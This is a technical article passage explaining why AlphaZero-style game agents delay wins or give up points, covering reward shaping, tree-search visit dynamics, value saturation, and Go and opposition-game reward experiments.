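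Perfect players would not have this problem. In a game without chance, every position is a forced win, a forced draw or a forced loss. A forced win is worth γ^T, which is always above 0, and a forced loss is worth −γ^T, which is always below it. So any γ between 0 and 1 puts wins above draws and draws above losses, and then prefers the shorter win. The conflict between speed and safety comes entirely from uncertainty about the result. (Blackwell's guarantee is for a single decision-maker. It covers a two-player game if the opponent's policy is fixed, but in self-play the opponent keeps changing.)

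A designer can also make game length secondary to winning without using a discount. *Faster to Life*, a method in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021), counts only wins within a set number of moves. Schmidt and colleagues trained some of their agents with a bonus for speed.

### Why potential-based shaping keeps the tie

Another possible remedy is reward shaping, such as giving a chess agent a small reward for driving the enemy king towards the edge of the board. Whether this gives the agent a reason to mate sooner depends on the kind of shaping. The best-known kind, potential-based shaping, leaves quick and slow wins tied.

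In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns every position s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Boeckx and Neyt, who tried potential-based reward shaping in AlphaZero, credit Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) with showing that the extra reward does not change the set of optimal policies.

An example with γ = 1 shows why. Suppose the potential is 0.5 in a position where mate is available and, as the guarantee requires, 0 once the game is over. If the agent mates at once, it gets 1 for the win and 0 − 0.5 from the shaping, for a total of 0.5. Suppose instead that it plays an idle move that lowers the potential to 0.3, the next moves restore it to 0.5, and the agent then mates. The shaping terms are −0.2, +0.2 and −0.5, and the win adds 1, so the total is again 0.5. Over a whole game, each intermediate potential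 is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping always sums to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting position. Every policy receives this same amount, so policies that were tied without shaping remain tied.

With γ < 1, the discounted shaping terms cancel in the same way and again sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent then prefers faster wins because of the discount rather than the shaping.

Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each move breaks the tie between quick and slow wins, since the total reward for a win in 40 moves is now 0.039 lower than for a win in 1. Each deduction equals the change in a potential of −0.001 times the number of moves played, but the penalty is not potential-based because it leaves out the final step, in which the potential returns to 0 when the game ends. After 40 moves, that step would add back the full 0.04 and restore the tie.

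The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping attractive. In *Coast Runners*, the boat circled because each lap earned points. If the points had come from a potential with γ = 1, a lap that ended in the state where it began would have earned nothing. Because of this cancellation, potential-based shaping can't create a new loophole or a preference for speed.

The guarantee covers which policies are optimal but not which of them a learner will find, and that matters when thousands are tied. A potential that rises as mate approaches might help an agent discover quick mates early in training and then keep playing them out of habit, even though they never earn more total reward than slower ones.

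The guarantee also doesn't cover every use of the formula. In one of Boeckx and Neyt's methods, the search adds 0.15 times F to the network's value for each new position it reaches. It includes only the last step's F, so the terms no longer cancel, and positions that the network values equally can end up with different totals. That could break ties in either direction, depending on Φ. The value estimate is still trained on the plain result, and Boeckx and Neyt switched the shaping off for testing.

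They wanted the agent to learn faster, not to finish games sooner, and measured how many rounds of training it needed to match a strong Othello program. Shaping only the search did slightly worse than ordinary AlphaZero. Combining it with an extra network output that predicts Φ did better, but the margin shrank as the number of simulations grew. Othello is also poorly suited to testing for an effect on delay, because each move fills a square and a game can't last much beyond 60 moves.

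## How tree search and training turn a tie into a habit

When a fast win and a slow one earn the same reward, AlphaZero delays habitually if its search keeps visiting a delaying move more often than the finishing move. The reward cannot cause that difference, so the cause must be how the search distributes its visits and how training feeds the result back into the network.

### The selection rule

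At every position in the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, p(a) is its prior, n(a) is its visit count, and N is the total visit count for all moves from this position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits.

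Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to the other moves slowly raise it. The search therefore keeps visiting the move with the highest score until that score falls level with the rest. Setting the scores equal and solving for the visit counts gives an estimate of how the visits will end up.

### A finishing move that loses the vote

Suppose the winning side has only two moves worth considering. The finishing move ends the game at once, so every simulation through it returns the actual result and Q = 1. The delaying move keeps the win, and the search estimates its Q at 0.99. The network's prior is 0.85 for the delaying move and 0.15 for the finishing move, and c = 1.25.

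After 64 simulations, √N is 8. If n of the visits went to the delaying move, the scores are equal when

0.99 + 8.5/(1 + n) = 1 + 1.5/(1 + 64 − n)

The solution is n ≈ 54.5, which makes both sides about 1.143. The delaying move gets about 85 per cent of the visits even though its value is 0.01 lower, because that gap is tiny compared with bonuses of about 0.15. As the search grows, the bonuses shrink and the gap matters more. The table shows the delaying move's share of the visits for c = 1.25 and for a much smaller c.

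| Simulations | c = 1.25 | c = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 85% | 52% |
| 800 | 82% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 31% | 2% |

The two moves have equal visit counts when the number of simulations, N, is about (2c × difference in priors ÷ difference in values)². With c = 1.25, that is (2 × 1.25 × 0.7 ÷ 0.01)² = 175², or about 30,600 simulations. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training.

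In matches, the agent always plays the most-visited move, so a moderate preference in the search becomes a fixed habit. After a search of 10,000 simulations, it would delay every time in a match but only two times in three in training, where it draws its moves at random.

These figures are approximate because visits come in whole numbers, a real position has more than two moves, and Q changes during the search instead of staying at 0.99. Some programs also increase c slowly as the number of visits grows.

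The Hex agent that delayed its wins also searched 64 nodes per move, but the column for c = 1.25 does not apply to it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that the best c for his agents was about 1/16, compared with 2 in earlier work, and was unsure why. A c this small gives the prior much less weight. With the priors in the example, a value gap of just over 0.01 would put the finishing move ahead after 64 simulations. A gap of about 0.015 would be enough even if the network had put its entire prior on the delaying move.

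In most of the 100 runs on the hand-composed Hex position, the search still favoured the slower move. If that move and the faster one took nearly all the visits, their values must have been within a hundredth or two of each other. An agent with c = 1.25 could delay even if the values were much further apart.

### Search as regularised policy optimisation

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the selection rule approximately solves an optimisation problem. DeepMind's engineers had designed the rule by hand, without that problem in mind. The problem is to find the move probabilities y that maximise

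Σ q(a)·y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from y, where q(a) is the search's value for move a. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p(a)·log(p(a)/y(a)) over all moves. It is 0 when y equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularisation. Its weight depends on the size of the search:

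λ = c√N / (M + N)

where M is the number of legal moves. The exact solution, which Grill and colleagues write as π̄, is

π̄(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the example with c = 1.25, λ is about 0.15 after 64 simulations, 0.0125 after 10,000 and 0.004 after 100,000. The search responds strongly to a value gap of 0.01 only once λ has fallen to about 0.01.

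Now suppose that every move has the same value q. Then α − q(a) is the same for all of them, and the probabilities add up to 1 only if α − q = λ. The formula reduces to

π̄(a) = p(a)

The search returns the prior unchanged for any c and N. Real visit counts only approximate this solution. Grill and colleagues prove that, if π̄ stays constant during the search, no move's share of the visits (counting one extra visit for each move) differs from π̄ by more than (M − 1)/(M + N). With 30 legal moves (M) and 800 simulations (N), this bound is about 0.035.

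### How training preserves the preference

Training then moves the network towards the search probabilities. In an exact tie, the values do nothing to correct an accidental preference, so if the search has returned the prior, training has nothing to change. A network that happens to put 0.85 on a delaying move will produce a search that puts about 0.85 on it, and the next network will learn 0.85 again. A network that began with 0.15 would be just as stable.

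In a near-tie, by contrast, the search moves the probabilities a little towards the better move, and training makes the result the starting point for the next search. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the network matches the search perfectly after each round of training. With c = 1.25, 800 simulations and a steady gap of 0.01, the delaying move's probability falls from 85 to 82 per cent after one round and below half after eight. Falling below half takes about 76 rounds at a gap of 0.001 and never happens at a gap of 0.

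Training can therefore remove a habit that a single search would barely change, provided that the gap is real and in the same direction each time. A network's errors are less consistent, so if it rates the delaying move slightly too high in one round and slightly too low in the next, the shifts partly cancel.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* provides evidence that preferences pass from the search into the network. Lovering and colleagues tested when the Hex agent could first use a pattern such as the bridge to win, and when the network's internal activity first represented that pattern. The agent could use the pattern first. They conclude that the search discovers such patterns and that the network absorbs them as it learns to match the search. This is a correlation during training, and they didn't track a preference for delay. But the network learns to match the search whether or not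 a preference is useful, so it should absorb an idle preference too.

The original preference for the slower move may come from a learned preference for bridges, since the slower move in the hand-composed endgame formed one. Bridges are good moves through most of a game of Hex, and a network that has learned to favour them may keep doing so when a plain connecting move would end the game. Because the slower move still wins, training on the result does little to correct this.

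### Why the values of winning moves run together

A tree search works with estimates, and in the two Hex endgames those estimates were nearly equal. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* suggests that this is why the search did not clearly favour the quickest moves.

Value estimates tend to saturate, or bunch up near their maximum of 1, in won positions, partly because of the training loss. Valuing a certain win at 0.99 gives a squared error of only 0.0001, so a more precise estimate would barely reduce the loss. The network's design can weaken the training signal further. AlphaZero-style networks commonly pass the value through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat near the ends. When the game ends in a win, the gradient of the loss with respect to tanh's input is proportional to (1 − v)(1 − v²), where v is the value estimate, so it is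 about 1,300 times smaller at v = 0.99 than at v = 0.6.

Even with saturation, the search tends to value an immediate win slightly more than a delayed one, although the reward is the same for both. It scores the immediate win by the rules, at exactly 1, but scores a delaying move by averaging network estimates that usually fall a little short of 1. This advantage was evidently too small to decide the move in the hand-composed Hex position.

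A win several moves away has no such advantage until the search reaches the end of the game. Until then, every candidate move has only an estimated value, and when the estimates are all close to the maximum, the differences between them may be mostly error. A chess program with an extra rook may rate a useful king move at 0.991 and a useless one at 0.993. The search will then favour the useless move, and if the prior favours it too, nothing in the search will correct the mistake.

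Some programs rescale the values before using them. In the version of the search that Grill and colleagues used, the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the values in a won position run only from 0.95 to 1, a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.2, which has the same effect on the visits as cutting c from 1.25 to 1/16. But if the search has looked at even one line that loses outright, the values run from −1 to 1, and the same gap shrinks to 0.005.

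### Finishing moves that the search visits too late

A finishing move with a very low prior may get no visits, so its value of 1 never enters the comparison. Whether this happens depends on the value the program assigns to a move before trying it. Boeckx and Neyt start each move at the network's value for the current position and count it as visited once. In a won position this is close to the value of the leading move, so with c = 1.25 a prior of about 0.25 per cent is enough for a move to get a real visit within 800 simulations. Grill and colleagues start each move at the lowest value in the tree, which is 0 after rescaling. If the leading move is near 1, an untried move then needs a prior of about 3 per cent to get a visit.

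The search may also find a quick win too late, because visit counts include all the simulations run before the discovery. If the search finds a forced mate after 700 of 800 simulations, the remaining 100 visits cannot overturn another move's lead of several hundred visits. Grill and colleagues list this lag among the weaknesses of visit counts and propose using the exact solution π̄ instead, because it responds to a new value immediately.

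They tested the idea on video games and simulated robots, not board games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a version that used π̄ throughout clearly outscored the standard search at 5 simulations per step, and the two scored comparably at about 24 or more. A program that delays only because its visit counts lag behind its values should improve with the same change.

Jones's Hex agent already used an adapted version of Grill and colleagues' exact solution, which Jones says allowed him to use far smaller searches. The agent still delayed wins, so a lag in the visit counts is an unlikely cause of its habit. This fits the formula, because the exact solution equals the prior when the values are equal.

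### Exploration noise and an opponent that is a copy

During training, AlphaZero adds noise to its priors. Silver and colleagues drew this noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. They set the distribution's parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. With values this low, each draw puts most of the noise on a few moves, so a neglected finishing move occasionally gets a large boost.

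Averaged over many draws, the noise gives every legal move the same weight. It therefore weakens a preference between tied moves, because the altered priors affect the search's visit counts and the network learns from those counts. If noise made up a quarter of the prior, two tied moves with priors of 0.85 and 0.15 would average about 0.76 and 0.24 after one round. Further rounds would bring both closer to 0.5, unless what the network learns from other positions widens the gap again.

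Noise corrects the accidental preference for one safe move over another, but an agent that chooses evenly among many safe moves is still slow to finish. Noise also adds visits to poor moves deeper in the game, since the agent sometimes plays a move because of the noise. These moves add a little randomness to the results from which the network learns its values, which makes small real differences harder to learn.

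The network learns to predict the results of games between copies of itself, so its value estimates depend on how well those copies play. A slack move that a strong outside opponent would exploit still earns +1 if the copy fails to exploit it, and the value estimate for the resulting positions stays near 1. The search may not expose the mistake, because the same network also supplies the priors for the opponent's replies. If the network gives the best reply a low prior, the search runs few simulations of that reply.

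A losing copy of the agent is also a poor training opponent, because it has no incentive to choose the defence that would exploit the winner's delay.

Boeckx and Neyt describe league training, in which agents with different objectives play one another continually, partly to keep an agent from forgetting how to beat earlier versions. Jones found that his Hex agents needed neither a league nor a large store of old games. They learned from about the last 64 moves on each of some 32,000 boards running in parallel.

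We don't know how much playing against a copy of itself contributes to an agent's delay. When a slack move leaves the win intact, as in the Hex endgame with three bridges, no opponent could punish it, so a stronger or more varied opponent should reduce only the delays that carry some risk.

### What a larger search should change

The formulas predict that the agent will delay less as the search grows if a finishing move is better by a steady margin, however small, because λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N and the margin eventually outweighs the prior. If the moves are exactly tied, a larger search should make no difference, since the solution equals the prior at every N.

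But the margin may shrink as the search grows. In the example, the delaying move's value was 0.99 because the search relied on imperfect estimates. In a larger search, more simulations through that move reach the end of the game and return +1, so its value should rise towards 1. If the gap shrank from 0.01 at 10,000 simulations to about 0.003 at 100,000, the delaying move would keep its 67 per cent. A more accurate search can turn a near-tie into an exact one, and the habit could then persist however large the search becomes.

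A habit that weakens with more search isn't necessarily a near-tie, either. An agent that delays because training never taught it to recognise a mate will also improve once its search is large enough to find the mate. The prediction is most useful in positions where the agent's value estimates already show that it has found the quick win.

Leela's users found a more complicated pattern. In *Ender 62 Released*, Kappe (2018) announced a Leela network trained for endgames, and a user named evalon32 replied with test results. For each type of endgame, such as king and queen against king, evalon32 took 1,000 positions and measured how likely Leela was to choose an optimal move, meaning one that led to the shortest mate, as the search grew from 1 node to 100,000. A separate measure counted every move that kept the win.

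As the number of nodes increased, the probability of an optimal move first fell and then rose. evalon32 found the same pattern with two other families of Leela networks and doubted it was a fluke. evalon32 asked for an explanation, but no one in the thread gave one.

We would expect the eventual rise if the search begins to reach the mates. The fall doesn't fit an explanation in which the prior favours delay and the search gradually corrects it. It could happen if the roles in the worked example were reversed, so that the prior favoured the shortest mate but the value estimates wrongly put a slower move ahead by 0.01. At one node, Leela relies on the prior alone, so it would choose the quick move. More search would then take visits away from that move, just as it took them from the delaying move in the table, until the search was deep enough to find the mate and correct the values.

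This is a guess, and the observation is informal. evalon32 tested isolated positions without the moves that led to them, and noted that how Leela handled the missing history made a significant difference, so the results may not carry over to whole games.

The Hex agents would allow a cleaner test, because Jones published the code and the trained models. He varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move and found that the agents played better with larger searches, but he did not count wasted moves. Lovering and colleagues looked for wasted moves, but only with a 64-node search, so neither study shows whether the delays shrink as the search grows.

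## Slack moves and narrow wins in Go

An agent that delays a win in Go can waste points as well as time, and spectators notice because points decide the game. Two players place black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 intersections, called points. Under Chinese rules, which applied in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, each player scores the points that their stones occupy or surround. White then adds 7.5 points, called komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first. If Black ends with 185 of the 361 points and White with 176, White's total is 183.5 and Black wins by 1.5.

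AlphaGo's reward didn't depend on the margin of victory. A win by 1.5 points received the same reward as a win by 50, so the program had no direct incentive to take points it didn't need.

### Move 167

AlphaGo played Black in the second game in March 2016, and Lee resigned after move 211. The professional player An Younggil called AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159 "brilliant". But commentators thought move 167 looked like a blatant mistake, and it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. An Younggil wondered whether a slack-looking move by AlphaGo was really "a declaration of victory". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the program had been confident of winning since the middle of the game, when the commentators could not yet tell who was ahead.

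One of AlphaGo's creators explained that the program tries to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin. If one plan had an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points and another had a 99 per cent chance of winning by 1.5 points, AlphaGo would choose the second.

This example is often used to explain slack moves, but its two plans have different expected rewards. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first plan's expected reward is 0.60 and the second's is 0.98. AlphaGo would give up 18.5 points of margin for a much safer win. The example doesn't explain why a program would give up points when doing so doesn't make a win more likely.

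### Indifference and caution

A slack move therefore has two explanations. An indifferent agent gives up points because the reward is the same for a narrow win as for a large one, just as it is the same for a slow win as for a fast one. A cautious agent gives up points because the lower-scoring move is more likely to win, so the reward favours the slack move.

Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) make the argument for caution in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*. Go involves no chance, so an agent that knew the exact final score after every move could maximise its score and would win whenever a win was possible. Yet many programmers believed that training an agent on the score doesn't work. The researchers' explanation is that a real agent only estimates the score, so a game without chance behaves like a game with chance from the agent's side. The more uncertain the position, the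 more widely the final score can vary.

Suppose the final margin after each move follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation measures how widely the margin varies around its average.

| Position | Move | Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Ambitious | +10 | 10 | 84% |
| Ahead | Quiet | +5 | 2.5 | 98% |
| Behind | Ambitious | −10 | 10 | 16% |
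| Behind | Quiet | −5 | 2.5 | 2% |

An agent that maximises its chance of winning plays the quiet move when it is ahead and the ambitious one when it is behind. Each choice lowers its average score by five points. An agent that maximises its average score makes the opposite choices, so it loses about 16 per cent of its games instead of 2 when it is ahead, and gives up most of its chance of a comeback when it is behind.

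A coin game in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust has the same structure. The player decides how many coins to flip, gains a point for each head, loses a point for each tail, and wants only to finish ahead of an opponent. The best strategy is to stop flipping once the lead is large enough and to gamble heavily when behind. A player who follows it will usually win narrowly or lose badly, although the average score is 0 because every flip is fair. Narrow wins can therefore come from good risk management, not only from indifference to the margin.

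The two explanations differ most clearly when the agent is far behind. A cautious agent should then take more risks, while an indifferent one should become careless because every move loses with nearly the same probability. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports signs of carelessness. It notes that programs of AlphaGo's type play badly in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones, because the chance of winning is little help in choosing moves there. It also notes that they choose inferior moves when ahead and often win by a small margin.

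Caution and indifference to the winning margin can both operate in one game. Early on, when much of the board is unsettled, a quiet move can considerably reduce the risk of losing. Near the end, when a strong program can calculate the remaining moves exactly, it has no risk left to reduce, so giving up points is evidence of indifference. Caution should also fade as a program's estimates improve, but indifference should remain, because even a perfect player would receive the same reward for every winning margin.

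Nobody outside DeepMind can settle which explanation fits move 167, because the company never released AlphaGo. The move's timing doesn't help much, since Lee played on for another 44 moves before he resigned. AlphaGo's training gives one weak reason to doubt pure indifference. It first learned to imitate human players, who generally take points when they safely can. If its values for the moves had been exactly tied, the search would have followed the network's prior, which one might expect to favour an ordinary point-taking move. But AlphaGo then trained by self-play, and its priors may no longer have resembled human habits by the time of the match.

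### Training on the score instead

If slack moves come only from indifference to the margin, a reward equal to the final margin should remove them without weakening the program, but if they come partly from caution, it should make the program lose more often. Pasqualini and colleagues trained an agent with this reward for the small 9×9 board. The agent, LZS, is a version of Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, modified to predict the score difference.

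LZS then played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, and lost 14. Metta found that it pressed for extra points in balanced positions, where a safer move would have been better, and that it couldn't sacrifice points to improve its chance of winning. These are the mistakes the table predicts for an agent that maximises its average score.

The researchers also compared LZS with SAI, a related program that the same group had trained on wins and losses through the same process. They ran 207 matches of 20 games each, using networks from different stages of training. LZS ended up about 1,500 Elo rating points weaker, which means it should win about one game in 5,600 against SAI. LZS had also stopped improving early, and enlarging its network brought no relevant gain over its last 400,000 training games.

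These figures come from the first version of the paper. A major revision replaced it in 2023 and presents the theory about uncertainty, along with a further check by a human expert.

The result is strong evidence that replacing the reward this way produces a much weaker player, but it is less clear that the lack of caution caused the weakness. Learning to predict a score is harder than learning to predict a winner, and the researchers took the training process from a program that predicted winners. LZS may have learned less about Go, in which case it would have lost to good players even if it had played more cautiously.

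Metta's games link the weakness to the reward, but they depend on one person's style and judgement. A single opponent can find one flaw and exploit it in every game, and a co-author who knows the hypothesis may be quicker to notice moves that fit it. The 14 losses also lack a baseline. A win-trained program of equal strength, playing the same positions against him, would have shown whether the overreaching was specific to training on the score.

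Tree search also causes a problem, because it averages the values of many positions. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* warns that a small chance of an enormous win can then outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes a position in which a player will probably lose by a little but has a slim chance of capturing a big group of stones. If Black loses by 2.5 points nine times in ten and wins by 49.5 points otherwise, Black's average margin is +2.7 points. An agent that maximises its score would rate this position as good for Black, although Black loses 90 per cent of the time.

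A score-based reward is not always worse, though. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) tested both rewards in Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles to score points. Each program used a tree search with 400 simulations and no trained network. The program rewarded by score difference won 48 of 50 games moving second and 45 of 50 moving first.

A likely reason is that 400 score differences contain much more information about which move is better than 400 wins and losses do. The scale of the rewards may have mattered too. If both programs used the same exploration constant, score differences of 10 or 20 points would have made the score-based program explore much less than the one with rewards of ±1. Either way, a score can be the better guide for a program that can barely tell good moves from bad. The strongest Go programs judge moves far better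 than that, so misjudging risk matters more for them.

### Narrow wins before self-play

Go programs were winning games by half a point about a decade before AlphaGo. The Monte Carlo programs of the late 2000s, such as Crazy Stone and MoGo, estimated the value of a move by playing partly random games, called playouts, from that move and counting the wins. They did not learn from self-play, and most of their knowledge of Go came from their programmers. But because they, too, counted only wins, they tended to let a large lead shrink.

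When it is well ahead, a program of this kind has trouble telling a good move from a slack one. Suppose the good move leads to an average margin of 30 points and the slack one to 25, each with a standard deviation of 10. The good move then wins 99.9 per cent of its playouts and the slack one 99.4 per cent, a gap of half a percentage point. With 1,000 playouts for each move, random variation typically shifts the measured gap by about 0.3 percentage points, so the program can pick the slack move by chance. The reward slightly favours the good move, but the program needs many more playouts to detect the difference reliably.

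The programmers' remedy was dynamic komi, in which the program uses a komi different from the real one and adjusts it as the game goes on. If the program is well ahead, it gives the opponent imaginary points until the game looks close. With 25 such points in the example, the good move wins 69 per cent of its playouts and the slack one 50 per cent. Random variation rises to about 2 percentage points, but the gap is now 19, so the program is very unlikely to choose the slack move. When the program is well behind, for instance at the start of a handicap game, it gives itself the imaginary points instead.

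The drawback is that the program now tries to win by more than 25 points. Suppose one plan leads to an average margin of 24 points with a standard deviation of 2, and another to an average of 30 points with a standard deviation of 20. The first plan practically never loses, while the second loses about 7 per cent of the time. But the first beats the imaginary komi in only 31 per cent of playouts and the second in 60 per cent, so the program takes the risky plan. A smaller bonus reduces this danger but also makes good and slack moves harder to tell apart. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* calls the results of an earlier attempt at a virtual bonus unclear.

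These older programs show that self-play isn't necessary for narrow wins. It is enough that a program counts only wins and cannot measure small differences between winning moves. Self-play could still make the habit more stable, because training copies the search's accidental preferences into the network.

### Adding the score without replacing the win

SAI makes dynamic komi part of what the network learns. An ordinary AlphaGo-type network estimates the chance of winning at one fixed komi. SAI's network estimates how that chance changes as either side receives bonus points, so the search can target a larger margin without retraining the network. Francesco Morandin and colleagues first tested the idea on a 7×7 board and extended it to 9×9 in *SAI* (2019).

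To learn how the chance of winning depends on the bonus, the network needs examples of similar positions with different komi. In the conference version of the work, Morandin, Amato and colleagues describe branching training games, in which the program takes a position from one game, changes the komi and plays on. They criticise an earlier method that used each self-play game to train 41 separate win rates, one for each bonus value, because a single game is a weak basis for so many estimates.

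*SAI* also contains one of the few measurements of how often a winning program plays slack moves. The researchers couldn't test AlphaGo, so they used a very strong Leela Zero network, which won all 200 of its games against a weak opponent. SAI, set to aim for high scores, won 194 games against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program, in shuffled order and without knowing which program had played. They judged that the winner played no inferior moves in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. If the programs were equally prone to slack moves, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 75 such comparisons. SAI's winning margins were also larger.

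Leela Zero's slack moves look more like indifference to the margin than caution. It beat this opponent in all 200 games, so giving up points can't have made it much safer. But the judges were amateurs, and they may have mistaken some precautions for inferior moves. The two programs also had different networks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aiming for a high score. It also can't show whether SAI won six fewer games because of that aim or because it was the weaker program.

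KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, adds the score directly to what the search maximises. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes it, the program adds a smaller score utility to the usual ±1 for winning or losing:

u_score(x) = c · f((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, b is the width of the board and c is the weight of the score. f increases with x from −1 to 1, and is steepest near x₀ and almost flat far from it. In KataGo's main training run in 2019, Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

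The flattening limits how much an enormous win is worth. With c = 0.4, the score adds or subtracts at most 0.4, so even the narrowest win is worth more than 0.6 and the narrowest loss less than −0.6. A slim chance of capturing a huge group therefore adds little. KataGo also predicts how uncertain the final score is and averages the utility over the range of likely scores, so a risky gain counts for less than it would if KataGo used only the average margin.

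This ranks any certain win above any certain loss, but when the result is uncertain it can favour a move with a lower chance of winning. Suppose a safe move wins 99 per cent of the time and has a score utility of 0.10, while an ambitious one wins 97 per cent of the time and has a score utility of 0.20. The safe move is worth 0.98 + 0.10 = 1.08 and the ambitious one 0.94 + 0.20 = 1.14, so KataGo would choose the ambitious move, tripling its risk of losing for the extra points. A small enough c would reverse the choice but also make the program less sensitive to points. Wu added the score to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, in which a program based only on wins and losses gives poor advice, and not to make it stronger.

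KataGo still gives up points when it gains enough by doing so. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a poster who appears to be its developer discussed adding an estimate of the lead, defined as the number of points that would make the position even. He warned that the search may predict a move that "loses points to gain winning chances", and that the estimate would then reflect that prediction. Because KataGo's objective rewards points, indifference to points is a less likely cause of such moves than it is in AlphaGo. They look more like the trade in the table, made by a player protecting a lead or gambling to recover from a deficit.

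## Experiments that change the objective

A direct test of the reward explanation would train two agents that differ only in their reward, one rewarded equally for every win and the other rewarded more for quick wins, and compare how long they take to finish. Schmidt and colleagues came close to running this test in a small board game. The developers of Leela and of DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for the board game Stratego, mainly wanted to stop an annoying habit, and did so without changing the reward.

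### Reward, search and inputs

If two training runs differ only in their reward, the reward must cause any consistent difference in how long the agents delay winning, though the effect may be indirect. A reward that depends on the length of the game gives the agent more information about each game. The agent may therefore finish sooner because it has learned the game faster, not because quick and slow wins no longer earn the same reward.

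A change to the search affects how the agent turns the network's output into a move. For example, a rule that picks the shorter of two certain wins would stop the agent from delaying a win, whether the delay came from equal rewards for both wins, a lopsided prior or visit counts that lag behind the values. The rule's success therefore doesn't show which of these caused the delay.

The designer can also keep the reward and the trained network fixed and change the information the network receives about the position. If the agent then finishes promptly, the network must already have learned how to finish, so ignorance can't fully explain the delay. But this doesn't show why the agent waits when its inputs are accurate.

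Only a change to the reward tests the reward explanation directly. In practice, designers often change both the reward and the search. Braun's chess program, for example, discounted both the values in its search and the results in its training targets. A search bonus can also affect what the network learns if the program uses the bonus in training games.

### Four rewards for the opposition game

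Schmidt and colleagues wanted agents to win quickly without a designer having to decide how much speed is worth compared with winning. They tested their method on the two-king race described earlier, which has a 3×9 board and a limit of 180 plies. They call it the opposition game, after the chess term for two kings facing each other so that whoever must move has to give way. The game suits this test partly because a program can play it perfectly.

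Each king can start on any of three squares, which gives nine starting positions. With perfect play, the player who moves first wins from six and loses from the other three.

The researchers trained agents with four rewards:

- The plain reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
- The hand-tuned reward for a win after t plies is 1 − t/180, and the loser gets the negative of that. A win in 11 plies is worth 0.939 and a win in 15 is worth 0.917.
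- The rank reward compares the game with recent training games. If a fraction f of those games ended worse for the same side, the reward is 2f − 1.
- The rank reward with a winning bonus also compares games, but makes the gap between winning and losing larger than the gap between a fast and a slow win.

The rank reward needs only an order of outcomes, from the quickest loss to the quickest win. Suppose the first player lost 45 of the last 125 games and won 80. A win faster than only five other wins ranks above those five and the 45 losses. That is 50 of the other 124 games, so f is about 0.40 and the reward is −0.19. A slow win can therefore earn a negative reward, though still a higher one than a loss.

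Schmidt and colleagues' bonus corrects this by treating each game as half of a two-game match in which the players swap sides. A player who wins both games gets a full point, but one who wins the match only on game length gets α points. With α = 0.5, the slow win in the example earns +0.08.

The table shows each reward's range when the recent games contain equal numbers of wins and losses. The figures for the two rank rewards are approximate.

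| Reward | Fastest win | Slowest win | Draw | Slowest loss | Fastest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Hand-tuned | near 1 | just above 0 | 0 | just below 0 | near −1 |
| Rank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Rank with bonus, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The value of an outcome under the rank rewards changes during training, so a network can't learn a fixed value for it. These agents therefore use a network that predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the number of plies remaining if the game is won and if it is lost. The program converts these predictions into a value using the current ranking. For example, if the network predicts a 60 per cent chance of winning in 11 more plies, a 35 per cent chance of losing in 14 and a 5 per cent chance of a draw, the value is 0.60 times the reward for that win, plus 0.35 times the reward for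 that loss, plus 0.05 times the reward for a draw.

The rest of the training followed AlphaZero on a small scale. Each generation consisted of 25 self-play games, and the network trained on the last five generations. The search ran 180 simulations per move.

### Eighteen games against a perfect player

After every generation, the agent played 18 games against a perfect player, two from each starting position. Schmidt and colleagues scored these games with the hand-tuned reward, whichever reward the agent had trained on. An agent that plays perfectly wins nine games and loses nine, which cancel out to a total of 0. Weaker agents have a negative total, which the researchers report as a positive number of "demerits". An agent that lost all 18 games immediately would get 18.

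The agents trained on the hand-tuned reward soon played optimally. Those trained on the plain reward took longer to unlearn moves that ran out the clock, and they never reached 0 demerits. The agent with the rank reward started slowly because it first needed a record of varied games to compare, but then learned quickly. The agent with the rank reward and bonus learned faster at first, then plateaued for a while.

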